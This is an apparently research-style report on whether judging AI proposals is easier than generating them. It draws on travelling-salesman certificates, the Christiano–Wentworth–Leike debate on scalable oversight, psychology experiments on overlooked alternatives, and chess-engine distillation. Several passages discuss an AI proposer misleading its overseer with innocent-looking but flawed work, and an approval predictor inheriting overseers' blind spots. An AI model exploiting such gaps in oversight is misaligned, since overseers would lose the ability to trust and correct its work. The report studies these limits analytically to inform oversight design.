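The same idea works for tours. *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* (Cook, 2017) describes how, in 1954, a team led by George Dantzig found the shortest tour through Washington, D.C., and one city in each of the 48 states, and proved that it was the shortest. The team used a relaxed version of the problem, in which the salesman may travel fractions of a leg. Every real tour is also a solution of the relaxed problem, so if multipliers show that no relaxed solution is shorter than the proposed tour, no real tour is shorter either.

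The 1954 proof was short enough to check by hand. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a certificate that a tour is optimal for a far larger problem. A program that looks for good tours without guaranteeing the best had already found the tour. Proving that no shorter tour exists took more than 136 years of processor time. Checking the certificate took about 569 hours, roughly 2,000 times less.

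One set of multipliers in this certificate shows that no tour is more than about 0.0007% shorter than the proposed one, which would satisfy any overseer who allows a realistic margin. To rule out even smaller improvements, the certificate divides all possible tours into groups and supplies multipliers for each group.

Even so, the checking program does a good deal of searching. It spends nearly all of its 569 hours confirming 826 of the limits that the multipliers apply to, by solving smaller travelling salesman problems. Applegate and colleagues say they could have shortened the check by storing more proofs, but the file would have been much larger. The proposer can therefore reduce the judge's work by sending a longer certificate.

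Some shortest tours probably have no short certificate showing that no other tour is shorter, in which case even a proposer with unlimited computing power couldn't write one. If every shortest tour had such a certificate, NP and co-NP would be the same class, and most computer scientists think they differ.

With everyday plans, it is also hard to know whether every alternative has been considered. The travel software could support the £310 flight with a list of Tuesday's trains, all cancelled, but the manager would have to trust that the list is complete and that nobody runs a coach. In the example with x and y, the limits are part of the problem, so no options exist outside them.

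The judge can often compute a bound without help, though a bound is less precise than a full certificate. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the cities without forming a loop. A computer can quickly find the shortest one, the minimum spanning tree, by repeatedly adding the shortest link that doesn't close a loop. Removing one leg from any tour leaves a spanning tree, so no tour is shorter than the minimum spanning tree. If that tree is 100 long and the proposed tour is 110 long, no other tour can save more than 10, or about 9%. The judge can therefore approve the proposed tour as within 10 of the shortest without constructing another tour.

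A bound can also be too loose to help. Suppose five towns lie along a straight road, with 100 miles between the first and last. The minimum spanning tree is 100 miles long, but every tour has to go out and back, so the shortest is 200 miles. A judge relying on the tree can conclude only that no tour is shorter than 100 miles, which isn't enough to confirm that the 200-mile tour is the shortest.

### When a perfect judge can be used as a planner

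Suppose a judge looks at any proposal and either returns a better one or correctly reports that none exists. One could use it to plan by starting with any proposal and asking for improvements until none remain. But if each improvement is tiny, this could take an enormous number of questions.

Schulz, Weismantel and Ziegler (1995), in *0/1–Integer Programming*, found a way to keep the number of improvements small. They write each distance in binary and start with only the leading digit. Once the judge reports that no tour is better for these rough distances, they add the next digit and continue from the current tour. Because that tour was the best at the previous level of detail, each new digit allows at most one improvement per pair of cities. Twenty cities make 190 pairs, and distances up to 1,000 miles take ten binary digits, so at most 1,900 improvements are needed to reach the shortest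 of 6 × 10¹⁶ tours.

A judge that can report only the length of the shortest tour, not the tour itself, can be used in much the same way. We ask for that length, then make the distance between one pair of cities enormous and ask again. If the answer stays the same, some shortest tour doesn't use that leg, so we leave the distance enormous. If the answer rises, we restore the original distance. After we do this for all 190 pairs, which takes 191 questions in total, exactly 20 legs still have their original distances, and together they form a shortest tour.

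A judge could compare an action with V\*(s), the value of the best option in the situation, instead of with rival actions. A judge that always knew V\*(s) exactly, in any situation, would be about as capable as a planner, because a short program could extract plans from it. In principle, a program could do this even with only yes-or-no verdicts from a perfect judge on whether an option is the best. Because the improvement question is NP-complete, the program could rewrite a question such as "is there a tour under 500 miles that avoids this leg?" as a question about whether some tour on another map can be improved.

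All these procedures change the distances or the map, so they need a judge that works in unfamiliar situations. If the judge only gives yes-or-no verdicts on tours of one fixed map, a "no" rules out one of 6 × 10¹⁶ tours and provides little information about the rest. A threshold judge provides even less, since it only adds up 20 distances.

An approval predictor is supposed to handle unfamiliar situations. Suppose its overseer applies the best-option test, approving an action only if no better option exists, and is always right. A predictor that always matches her verdicts must be about as capable as a planner, but it doesn't have to work like one. It might set an upper bound on how good any alternative could be, without generating any alternatives.

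### A predictor that is usually right

NP-completeness results concern methods that are right in every case, which no real predictor is. Even if P and NP differ, a fast judge could be right on 99% of the maps people ask about. The 1977 proof shows only that such a judge would fail on some maps, and the maps in the proof are encoded puzzles that a delivery firm would have no reason to use.

A judge like this is also much harder to use as a planner. If it gets each question wrong 1% of the time, independently, it answers all 191 questions in the procedure above correctly only about 15% of the time. Its error rate would probably be higher than that 1%, because a map with enormous distances between neighbouring cities doesn't resemble the maps the judge was trained on.

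The predictor also only has to predict the overseer's verdict, not establish whether that verdict is right. If Hugh spends several hours on a 1,000-city tour, finds nothing shorter and approves it, then "approve" is the correct prediction even if a shorter tour exists. This helps less as Hugh becomes more capable, because his verdicts come closer to the truth.

The predictor's average accuracy is a weaker point in its favour, because Arthur picks the action with the highest predicted rating. A predictor that is wrong about one action in a hundred can be wrong much more often about the actions he takes.

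A judge with limited time to search for alternatives also has to decide where to look. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first may hold gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8. The second may hold silver, worth 3, and the third copper, worth 2, each with probability 1/2. Not digging is worth 1. Testing for silver takes three units of time, testing for gold or copper takes two, and the robot has five units. Its best policy is to test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since only gold would change where it digs. If it doesn't, it should test for copper.

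Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the best test to run first is NP-hard in general (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even when each option needs at most one simple test. Weitzman's rule for exploring sources in order of their reservation values is easy to compute, but it applies when each look subtracts a set amount from the payoff. A fixed time limit is harder to handle because all the tests together have to fit within it. So a judge with a deadline can't count on choosing the best alternatives to check, though it can often choose reasonable ones.

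### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

People who argue over whether evaluation is easier than generation use some examples about whether a proposal is good enough and others about whether anything better exists. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as the same question.

In Christiano's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. To confirm that no better option exists, the overseer compares the proposed box with the other one. She doesn't have to search for alternatives because the example supplies both boxes, so the only difficulty is estimating the probability that each contains the diamond.

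Christiano's rule on Arbital is that the overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, but nothing more. Suppose she is choosing between two boxes, and a third is behind a curtain. If neither she nor the system could have noticed the third box, she can ignore it. But if the system has noticed it and she hasn't, she may approve one of the first two when the third is clearly better. The rule therefore limits how far the overseer must search to confirm that nothing better exists, but she still has to know about every option the system could find.

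He expects AI assistants to help the overseer keep up, and he considers whether they can help her understand everything the system understands a key open question. If the system learns from real ratings, someone has to produce them, so the overseer might only be able to reflect for something like a week with existing AI systems.

Leike's general principle rests partly on the belief that NP is larger than P, which his talk gives as the classic example from computer science. If that belief is right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check and hard to find. But this doesn't imply anything about problems outside NP, and confirming that no better tour exists is probably one of them. Leike also mentions sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well. They are comparing opponents who are already on the field, so they don't have to search for one.

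Leike's software example is closer to what an overseer would face. If a language model has written a large program, a person will struggle to find every bug, but can fairly easily check a bug that another model points out. This lets the person confirm that the program isn't good enough, but to confirm that it is, they must know that no bugs remain. Leike therefore assumes an assistant that is perfect at finding them.

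John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives an example where generating a solution is easier than checking one. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people get the intuition that checking is easier from NP, a class of problems defined as those whose solutions are easy to check.

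Halting is a "good enough" property, because whether a program halts doesn't depend on what other programs do. The difficulty is all in look-ahead, which here means working out what the program would do if it ran. The example shows that judging can be extremely hard, but gives no reason to think it requires comparing alternatives.

Christiano replies with the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. The judge doesn't need them, because she can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one they can't understand can ask the programmer to try again. This works well for judging whether an action is "good enough", because there are plenty of clear cases and the judge loses little by rejecting the unclear ones.

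Rejecting every unclear case works less well when the standard is that no better option exists. A tour can't beat the shortest possible tour by a margin, the way a pile can be six inches taller than it needs to be. If only the best tour would pass and it has no short certificate, the judge rejects every tour. Accepting tours within a generous margin of the best helps if the judge also has a good lower bound, as with the tour of 110 and the tree of 100.

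Wentworth objects that the main danger is programs that seem obviously fine, not the unclear cases. A proposer trying to mislead the judge will look for such programs, and the judge won't think to send them back. He adds that people can review papers and detect fraud only because nobody expects them to catch everything. Christiano accepts that they don't catch everything, but thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegating work to AI systems useful. He also argues that if a program contains a trick, somebody can point it out, and the judge will then see that the program wasn't obviously fine. He thinks finding a security hole in software is very hard, but checking a correct report of one is usually easy. He asks for a counterexample in which people can't recognize a hole even after someone shows it to them.

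Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice such holes if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He cites juries, which he considers unreliable even though lawyers on both sides point out the flaws in each other's arguments. Christiano replies that one can look for flaws that take an hour to verify, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common they are. For software, one can also settle the matter by carrying out the attack. He has looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and says that lay people can recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explains them.

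Christiano's argument is stronger on reported flaws, because he describes tests that could prove him wrong. Jury verdicts are weak evidence for Wentworth, since juries can go wrong for reasons other than failing to follow an argument. But a reader of the exchange pointed out that fixing each reported problem doesn't establish that none remain, and Christiano's reply leaves this open. Similarly, once someone has found a shorter tour, a judge can easily check it without searching herself. If nobody reports one, her confidence that none exists should depend on how well people looked.

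Wentworth gives a later example, about shopping, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that if he researched a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way he hadn't noticed. He thinks these flaws make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix, but that manufacturers don't fix them because buyers can't see them. He believes Christiano must regard such cases as rare, since Christiano expects people to be able to delegate difficult work and check the results.

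Here the verdict is "nothing clearly better", and the alternatives include products that nobody makes. Leike uses shopping to argue the opposite, since choosing the smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one. But his buyer compares only phones that are already on sale. A buyer may pick the best phone in the shop and never find out that a better one could have been made for the same price, so both arguments can be right.

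A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that almost any product could be improved with enough effort, but a buyer has much less effort to spend and only wants something that makes life better. Most of the objects in Wentworth's house would meet that "good enough" standard. Another reader made the same point about chairs, which are easy to sit on and judge. Wentworth answered that a badly positioned chair can put your neck at an awkward angle without your noticing, and that the soreness comes only after a long time. A chair that hurts your neck may not be good enough, so this flaw is different from missing out on a better chair.

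Wentworth also says in the comments that most real problems are outside NP, because he couldn't write down a formal test for whether a particular fridge is the best option for him by his own long-term values. His explanation is that he doesn't understand those values well enough, so he would have the same trouble rating a single fridge without comparing it to others. His example of a contractor's code is about whether the code is good enough. He would have to check that it does what he wants and has no security holes, and he says that expressing what he wants formally can take as much work as writing the code.

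The AI researcher Jason Wei has since made a more qualified version of the claim that evaluation is easier. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, says that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, some take about the same effort, and others are harder to verify. His examples look like this when sorted by the verdict they require:

| Wei's example | Effort to verify, compared with solving | What the judge has to confirm |
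|---|---|---|
| A completed sudoku | Much less | Good enough: the grid obeys the rules |
| A website like Instagram | Much less | Good enough: it works |
| The sum of two 900-digit numbers | About the same | Good enough: the sum is correct |
| The facts in an essay | Often more | Good enough: every statement is true |
| A diet of bison and broccoli | Far more | Good enough: it benefits people in general |

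None of these cases requires the judge to rule out a better option, yet judging them can take anywhere from seconds to years. The diet is hard to judge because the judge must look ahead to effects that take years to appear.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, works on problems of this kind. Wei considers this problem easy to verify because a computer can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon. These checks give each arrangement an absolute rating, which is enough to tell which of two is better. But they can't show that an arrangement is the smallest possible, so the system can keep finding better arrangements without ever confirming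 that it has found the best one.

Wei also points out that people can make verification easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition maths problem, and a good set of test cases makes it quick to check a program. For the travelling salesman problem, the answer key is the length of the shortest tour. A judge who knows that the shortest tour of 20 cities is 870 miles can confirm that a proposed tour is the shortest by adding up its 20 distances. But someone has to find that length first, and it applies only to that map.

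## How people judge a single proposal

An approval predictor only has to predict the overseer's rating, and a human overseer may give that rating without looking for a better option. If people rarely think of options they weren't shown, a predictor can match their ratings without generating any alternatives. Psychologists have tested whether shoppers, students and fire commanders think of other options.

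### Approving without comparing

The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision about one purchase. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (*Opportunity Cost Neglect*, 2009) asked 150 students to imagine that a film they wanted was on sale for $14.99. Some chose between buying it and not buying it. For the others, not buying was worded as "keep the $14.99 for other purchases". The two wordings mean the same thing, so the change should not affect anyone who has already thought about what else the money could buy. But 75% of the first group said they would buy the film, compared with 55% of the second.

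The same thing happened when people chose between two products. When 110 business students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 one, 59% took the cheaper one. Adding the words "leaving you $300" to the cheaper option raised its share to 82%. Adding "spend $300 more" to the expensive option didn't raise the cheaper one's share, so drawing attention to the price difference isn't enough. In a version with real money, 88 students chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 mug. A similar reminder raised the cheaper mug's share from 40% to 60%, a borderline result for a group that small.

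Later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments, with 14,005 observations in total. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the original paper. Without the original experiments, which were outliers, the average fell to 0.16. For the film, an average-sized effect would reduce the share of buyers from 75% to about 67%, or to 69% without the original experiments. Almost all the choices in the 39 experiments were hypothetical.

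Someone who first thinks of the alternatives after a reminder may still buy the film, so a small effect doesn't mean that few people overlook them. Another of Frederick's experiments provides more direct evidence. Some of its 235 participants wrote down the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos before choosing. Only 13% of those who weren't given a reminder mentioned anything else they could buy with the money, compared with 30% of those who were. Some people may have thought of other purchases without writing them down, but most seem not to have thought of any.

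A tight budget may not make a manager think harder about what else the money could do. Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues ran five large experiments and found no support for earlier researchers' suggestion that being poor has this effect (*Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*).

The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts who make urgent, high-stakes decisions for a living. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents, most of them fires. They identified 156 points at which the officer could have done more than one thing. The interviewers first looked for signs that the officer had compared options, and asked for other descriptions of the decision only if they found none.

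At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognized a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action for it. They consciously compared options at 18, and at the other 11 they faced something unfamiliar and had to work out what could be done. Many couldn't name an alternative even when asked, so the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes had to suggest options themselves.

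Officers could also reject a course of action without having a better one in mind. One led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did less than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water weren't related in the usual way.

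In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a commander with a little time checks the first option that comes to mind by imagining carrying it out, and adjusts or drops it if something goes wrong in the imagined version. This check involves looking ahead on a single option, and the commander considers a second only if the first fails, much as in Simon's satisficing.

These were the officers' own recollections, some of incidents more than five years old. Nobody formally checked whether two researchers would classify the same decision the same way. The officers may also have made comparisons they weren't aware of. They were choosing their own actions, whereas an overseer judges someone else's. If a junior officer had proposed something unusual, the commander would probably have compared it with the usual response, which a commander knows from experience and doesn't have to search for.

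So a predictor of quick approval may not need to search over alternatives, because the people it imitates didn't. But it will also repeat their oversights. If the travel manager approves the £310 flight without thinking of the £90 train, an accurate predictor will approve the flight too.

### Ratings that change when a rival appears

Showing people an alternative can change how they judge a proposal, which suggests that they don't already compare each proposal with alternatives of their own. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. The difference among students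 who saw only one was weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce one that large about one time in ten, but the evidence for the reversal between the two conditions was much stronger.

In a second experiment, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Among students who saw only one candidate, those shown the candidate with better grades offered clearly more. Students who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, though this time the side-by-side difference was weak.

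Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. The students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant, but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. When they rated how clear an idea they had on a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. So students who saw only one candidate relied on the grades, and they gave weight to experience only when they could compare it with another candidate's.

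It isn't obvious which verdict is better in these cases, since a torn cover might matter more than extra entries. The better verdict is clearer in a later experiment by Hsee (1998). People who saw only one set of dinnerware valued it more highly if it had 24 intact pieces than if it had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as good, because the buyer can throw the broken pieces away, and people who saw both sets preferred it.

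Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies in which preferences changed in this way. They favour this explanation, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

The students who saw only one dictionary evidently didn't compare it with a typical one, perhaps because they didn't know what that was like. To predict their ratings, a model would have to learn that torn covers matter a lot and the number of entries hardly at all, which requires no search.

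But this is a problem for an agent that scores its options separately and picks the highest. The argument that comparisons cancel out assumed that Hugh has a fixed score u(a) for each action, whereas the students' scores depended on what else they could see. An agent trained on their separate ratings would choose the smaller dictionary, because comparing the ratings afterwards doesn't correct for what the students overlooked when they gave them. The same students would probably choose the larger dictionary if they saw both.

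One remedy is to rate options side by side, and another is to give the overseer a sense of scale. For example, if she knows that most music dictionaries have between 8,000 and 25,000 entries, she can tell that 10,000 is on the low side without looking at a second dictionary. She needs to know roughly what is usually available, but she doesn't have to come up with a specific alternative.

### Which rivals come to mind

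When people do think of alternatives, they think of only a few. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues, reports nine experiments with 3,972 people on which alternatives come to mind. In the first, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every dish they had considered, including any they had rejected immediately. They also rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

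About 66% of the dishes that came to mind scored above the midpoint for general liking, and 13% scored below it. Fewer suited the situation, with 49% above the midpoint for suitability and 33% below. But of the dishes people chose from their lists, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. People seem to think of options that have usually been good and then check whether they suit the current situation.

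People might recall what they eat most often, or their liking might be related to suitability. To rule out both explanations, Morris and colleagues used the months of the year. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, a task for which the points were irrelevant. Months that had earned more points were still more likely to come to mind, but once a month had come to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it. The effect on what came to mind was small but appeared in three experiments with 1,023 participants after exclusions. In a later experiment, it disappeared for people whose months lost points instead of earning them.

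The participants typically reported considering between two and four options. An approval predictor could imitate this process with little computation. It would store a rough score for each kind of trip, retrieve the best three or four, and check those against the day's conditions. By this report's definition, that is a search over alternatives, but a far smaller one than going through every itinerary.

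The shortlist is least useful in unusual situations, where past success is a poor guide. On a strike day, the manager may think first of the train, because it is normally the best choice, and never think of an overnight coach. A predictor that searched thoroughly would find the coach and predict that she would reject the flight, when she would approve it. To predict her verdicts accurately, it has to leave out the options she overlooks. This weakens the claim that an accurate predictor must plan unfamiliar trips well, because it must plan only about as well as the overseer, and an ordinary overseer in a hurry may plan quite badly.

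### Whether longer thought brings more rivals

Christiano's Hugh considers each action at length. One could therefore argue that more careful approval is more likely to depend on a search for alternatives, which strengthens the case that predicting it requires search too.

Some of the evidence supports the first step. Morris and colleagues found that people considered more options when they had more time. In Klein's interviews, officers compared options in only 5 of the 122 decisions that took less than a minute, but in 5 of the 9 that took more than five minutes. All nine came from a single fire at an oil pumping station. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, and they made many of the decisions in groups. Unfamiliarity or group discussion might explain the comparisons, rather than the extra time.

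In Frederick's stereo experiment, by contrast, thinking harder about the two stereos did not have the same effect as a reminder about the $300. Without the reminder, 66% of the people who simply chose took the cheaper stereo, compared with 70% of those who first listed advantages and disadvantages. With the reminder, the figures were 87% and 86%. One of the paper's authors once spent nearly an hour in a shop, unable to decide between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one. The salesman asked whether he would rather have the expensive stereo, or the cheaper one and $300 worth of CDs, and he bought the cheaper one moments later.

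No participant in these experiments deliberated for hours, so the results are weak evidence about Hugh. But they suggest that time alone isn't enough. An overseer can spend an afternoon examining the flight, the hotel and the risk of delay without thinking of the train. She is much more likely to think of it if her instructions tell her to look for alternatives, or if she applies the best-option test, which requires looking for them.

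An overseer who does look at alternatives also has to decide when to stop. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions, in which examining an action took one unit of time and carrying one out took 25. Unless past value was a perfect guide, the agent did best by examining between 2 and 12 of the actions that had been good in the past. Examining all 1,000 was never best. With only 20 actions, examining them all became more reasonable, especially when actions took a long time to carry out. So even a careful overseer may sensibly look at only a few alternatives when looking uses up time she needs for something else, a constraint the imaginary Hugh doesn't have.

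### Predicting a long deliberation

Even if Hugh searches for hours, a predictor may not need to, because a long deliberation can have an obvious outcome. Suppose the software proposes to save £200 by booking the hotel under a false name. Hugh might spend all afternoon looking up the law and the hotel's terms, but almost anyone could guess that he will say no. Similarly, if he compares forty ways of getting to Edinburgh on an ordinary Tuesday, anyone who knows the route can guess that he will prefer a train to the £310 flight.

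The stereo experiment is a modest example with real people. The choices of people who decided straight away predicted those of people who wrote lists to within four percentage points. This compares only groups, so individuals may have changed their minds in both directions, but writing lists didn't make the overall result harder to predict.

It matters how much Hugh's verdict depends on things that only a search would reveal. Suppose he applies the best-option test, rating a proposal 1 if he approves it and 0 if he rejects it. If past cases suggest a 97% chance that he will find something better than the flight, the flight's expected rating is 0.03, and the predictor can report that without searching. For an unfamiliar trip, the predictor might have no basis for predicting what he will find and report 0.5. Arthur works with expected ratings, so that isn't a mistake.

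It may not be much use, though. If two unfamiliar plans each get a 0.5 chance of approval, but Hugh would approve only one, Arthur can do no better than pick at random. To tell the plans apart, the predictor may have to look for the alternatives that Hugh would find. A high rate of correct predictions can also be misleading. If Hugh would approve only one of forty itineraries, a predictor that predicts he will reject all of them is right 97.5% of the time but doesn't help Arthur choose.

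The argument that careful approval involves a search over alternatives is therefore strongest when the overseer looks for alternatives, the situation is unfamiliar, and the search decides between plans that otherwise look equally good. Long deliberation alone doesn't imply such a search, because the overseer may spend the hours rating the proposal on an absolute scale, which requires predicting its consequences but not comparing it with other plans. Hsee's experiments suggest that the overseer would still need to know the range of what is usually available, or might give too little weight to whatever is hard to judge.

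## Training a network to score actions that a search has already judged

Suppose the travel manager checks every train, coach and flight before she rates a plan. An approval predictor that has to match her ratings could repeat her search each time. Alternatively, the firm could run the search on thousands of past trips and train the predictor on the results. This is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower procedure, such as a search, in one pass. It has four steps:

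1. The firm collects many situations, such as past trip requests with each day's prices and strike notices.
2. A search procedure scores several actions in each situation. The £310 flight gets a low score on an ordinary Tuesday and a high score on a strike day.
3. The network receives one situation and one action and predicts a score. A training program compares this with the search's score and slightly adjusts the network to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.
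4. The firm switches off the search, and the network scores new actions in new situations by itself.

The network's input has to show what kind of day it is. A strike notice is enough, and the network can use it without listing any trains.

The dispute is about the fourth step when the new trips are unlike the past ones. Chess is a demanding test because almost every game soon reaches a position that no earlier game contained.

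### Distilling a chess engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion scores. Running the evaluations one after another would take about 24 years.

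Stockfish reports an advantage c in hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues converted to a percentage chance of winning:

W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

A level position gives 50%, an advantage of one pawn gives 59%, and an advantage of three pawns gives 75%.

The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with 270 million adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in 16 layers. Its input is a position and one legal move. It gives a probability for each of 128 equal bands between 0% and 100%, and the average over the bands, weighted by those probabilities, is the move's score. The network doesn't receive the other moves or their scores. To play a game, a program has the network score each legal move separately and picks the move with the highest score. Arthur uses the same outer loop.

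When Stockfish scores a move, it compares alternative moves only at later turns, to find out what the given move leads to. So a network trained on these scores mainly learns to reproduce the results of look-ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength with Elo ratings, calculated from game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points against them. In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached 2895, which is grandmaster level, but it reached only 2299 against other programs on the site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

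A tournament between programs gives a better comparison with the teacher. The table also includes AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves and normally combine a network with a search.

| Program | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
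| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Without searching, the network solved almost as many of the 10,000 puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the network's training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

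This is good evidence that much of the work of a search can be done during training. Stockfish took about 1,525 milliseconds to evaluate all the moves in a position, and the network took 57. But at about 1.5 seconds saved per position, the network has to judge some 520 million new positions to make up for the time spent on labels, not counting the training itself. Ruoss and colleagues also say their networks are too slow to do well in computer tournaments with limited computing power, where a specialized engine makes better use of its time.

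### What the labels contain

Ruoss and colleagues compared three prediction targets, using a smaller network with 9 million parameters and labels from 1 million games. One version predicted the score of a given move. Another predicted the score of a position, and chose moves by checking which resulting position was worst for the opponent. A third predicted Stockfish's best move.

| What the network predicts | Labels from 1 million games | Puzzles solved | Chooses Stockfish's best move | Relative Elo with 40 million labels each |
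|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a move | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% | +252 |
| Score of a position | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% | +264 |
| Best move | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 |

Scoring moves worked best when it had about 30 times as many labels as the other methods. With 40 million labels each, scoring moves and scoring positions worked about equally well, and both worked much better than predicting the best move.

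This result could mean that judging moves is easier to learn than producing them, or that the labels used for judging contain more information. A label that names the best move doesn't record whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training a network on the scores of all the moves, not just the name of the best one, would close most of the gap. The experiment therefore supports training on detailed ratings rather than on a record of the best action, but it doesn't show whether judging is easier to learn than producing.

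The second row is also relevant to the best-option test, because a position's score estimates the V\*(s) that the test needs. If one network scores a proposed move at 55% and another scores the position at 80%, a judge could conclude without searching that a clearly better move exists. Ruoss and colleagues didn't try this combination. The errors of both networks would affect the verdict, but each network estimates its own score fairly well.

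They also varied the number of layers in the small network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The network solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Adding layers helped up to about eight, apart from an unexplained dip at four, and made little difference after that. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a deeper network can carry out a longer chain of steps. A search takes many steps, but recognizing complicated patterns may too, so the result doesn't show that the network searches.

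More careful labels made little difference. When Stockfish had 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50, the small network solved 83.3% of the puzzles instead of 84.0%. The variety of the examples mattered much more. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions from the training data. When they let positions appear as often as they do in real games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. A travel firm that mostly books the same few routes might have a similar problem, and could do better by training on each kind of trip equally often.

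### Drifting in won positions

The chess program had a weakness when it was winning easily, because its training labels did not distinguish between moves that were almost certain to win. If Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the mate will take. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these reports to 100%, so mate in three and mate in five got the same label. Any other move with more than about a 99.2% chance of winning also fell into the top band.

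In one game against a person, the small network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that forced mate in five. This did no harm by itself, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it may switch to a different winning plan, and then to another. Each extra move brings a small chance of a mistake, so the program can end up drawing or even losing a game it had practically won.

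All the scores in such a game can be correct, because if perfect play wins after either of two moves, both have a 100% chance of winning. A best-option test would approve both, so it wouldn't help. The absolute rating leaves out how quickly each move wins, which Stockfish's output included before the conversion removed it.

An overseer could restore this by deducting a little for every extra move. The deduction would have to be large enough to change the band, since each of the 128 bands is about 0.8 percentage points wide and a deduction of 0.1 points would usually leave the score in the same one. Absolute ratings lose small differences in the same way when rare disasters take up most of a fixed scale. An approval-directed agent could drift similarly. If two itineraries score equally, Arthur might switch the booking from one to the other every morning unless Hugh's ratings include the cost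 of switching.

Ruoss and colleagues used a different remedy. When the five best moves all score above 99%, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and then plays whichever of them Stockfish rates highest. The program therefore uses search to help finish won games, so its results don't come purely from the network.

### A scorer for robots

Most tasks have no equivalent of Stockfish, but a simulator can sometimes take its place. *Look Before You Leap* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies distillation to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the tested models succeeded on 33% of single attempts, but when a model had 32 attempts at a task, at least one succeeded 92% of the time. A judge that recognized good actions in advance might therefore help a lot.

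Xie and colleagues leave the robot's model unchanged and train a separate scorer. Its training labels come from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences in the simulator. The search follows a promising branch and adds an action that the robot's model proposes. The model then continues from there until the task ends or time runs out. The search uses the result to update the average score of every action along the branch, then repeats.

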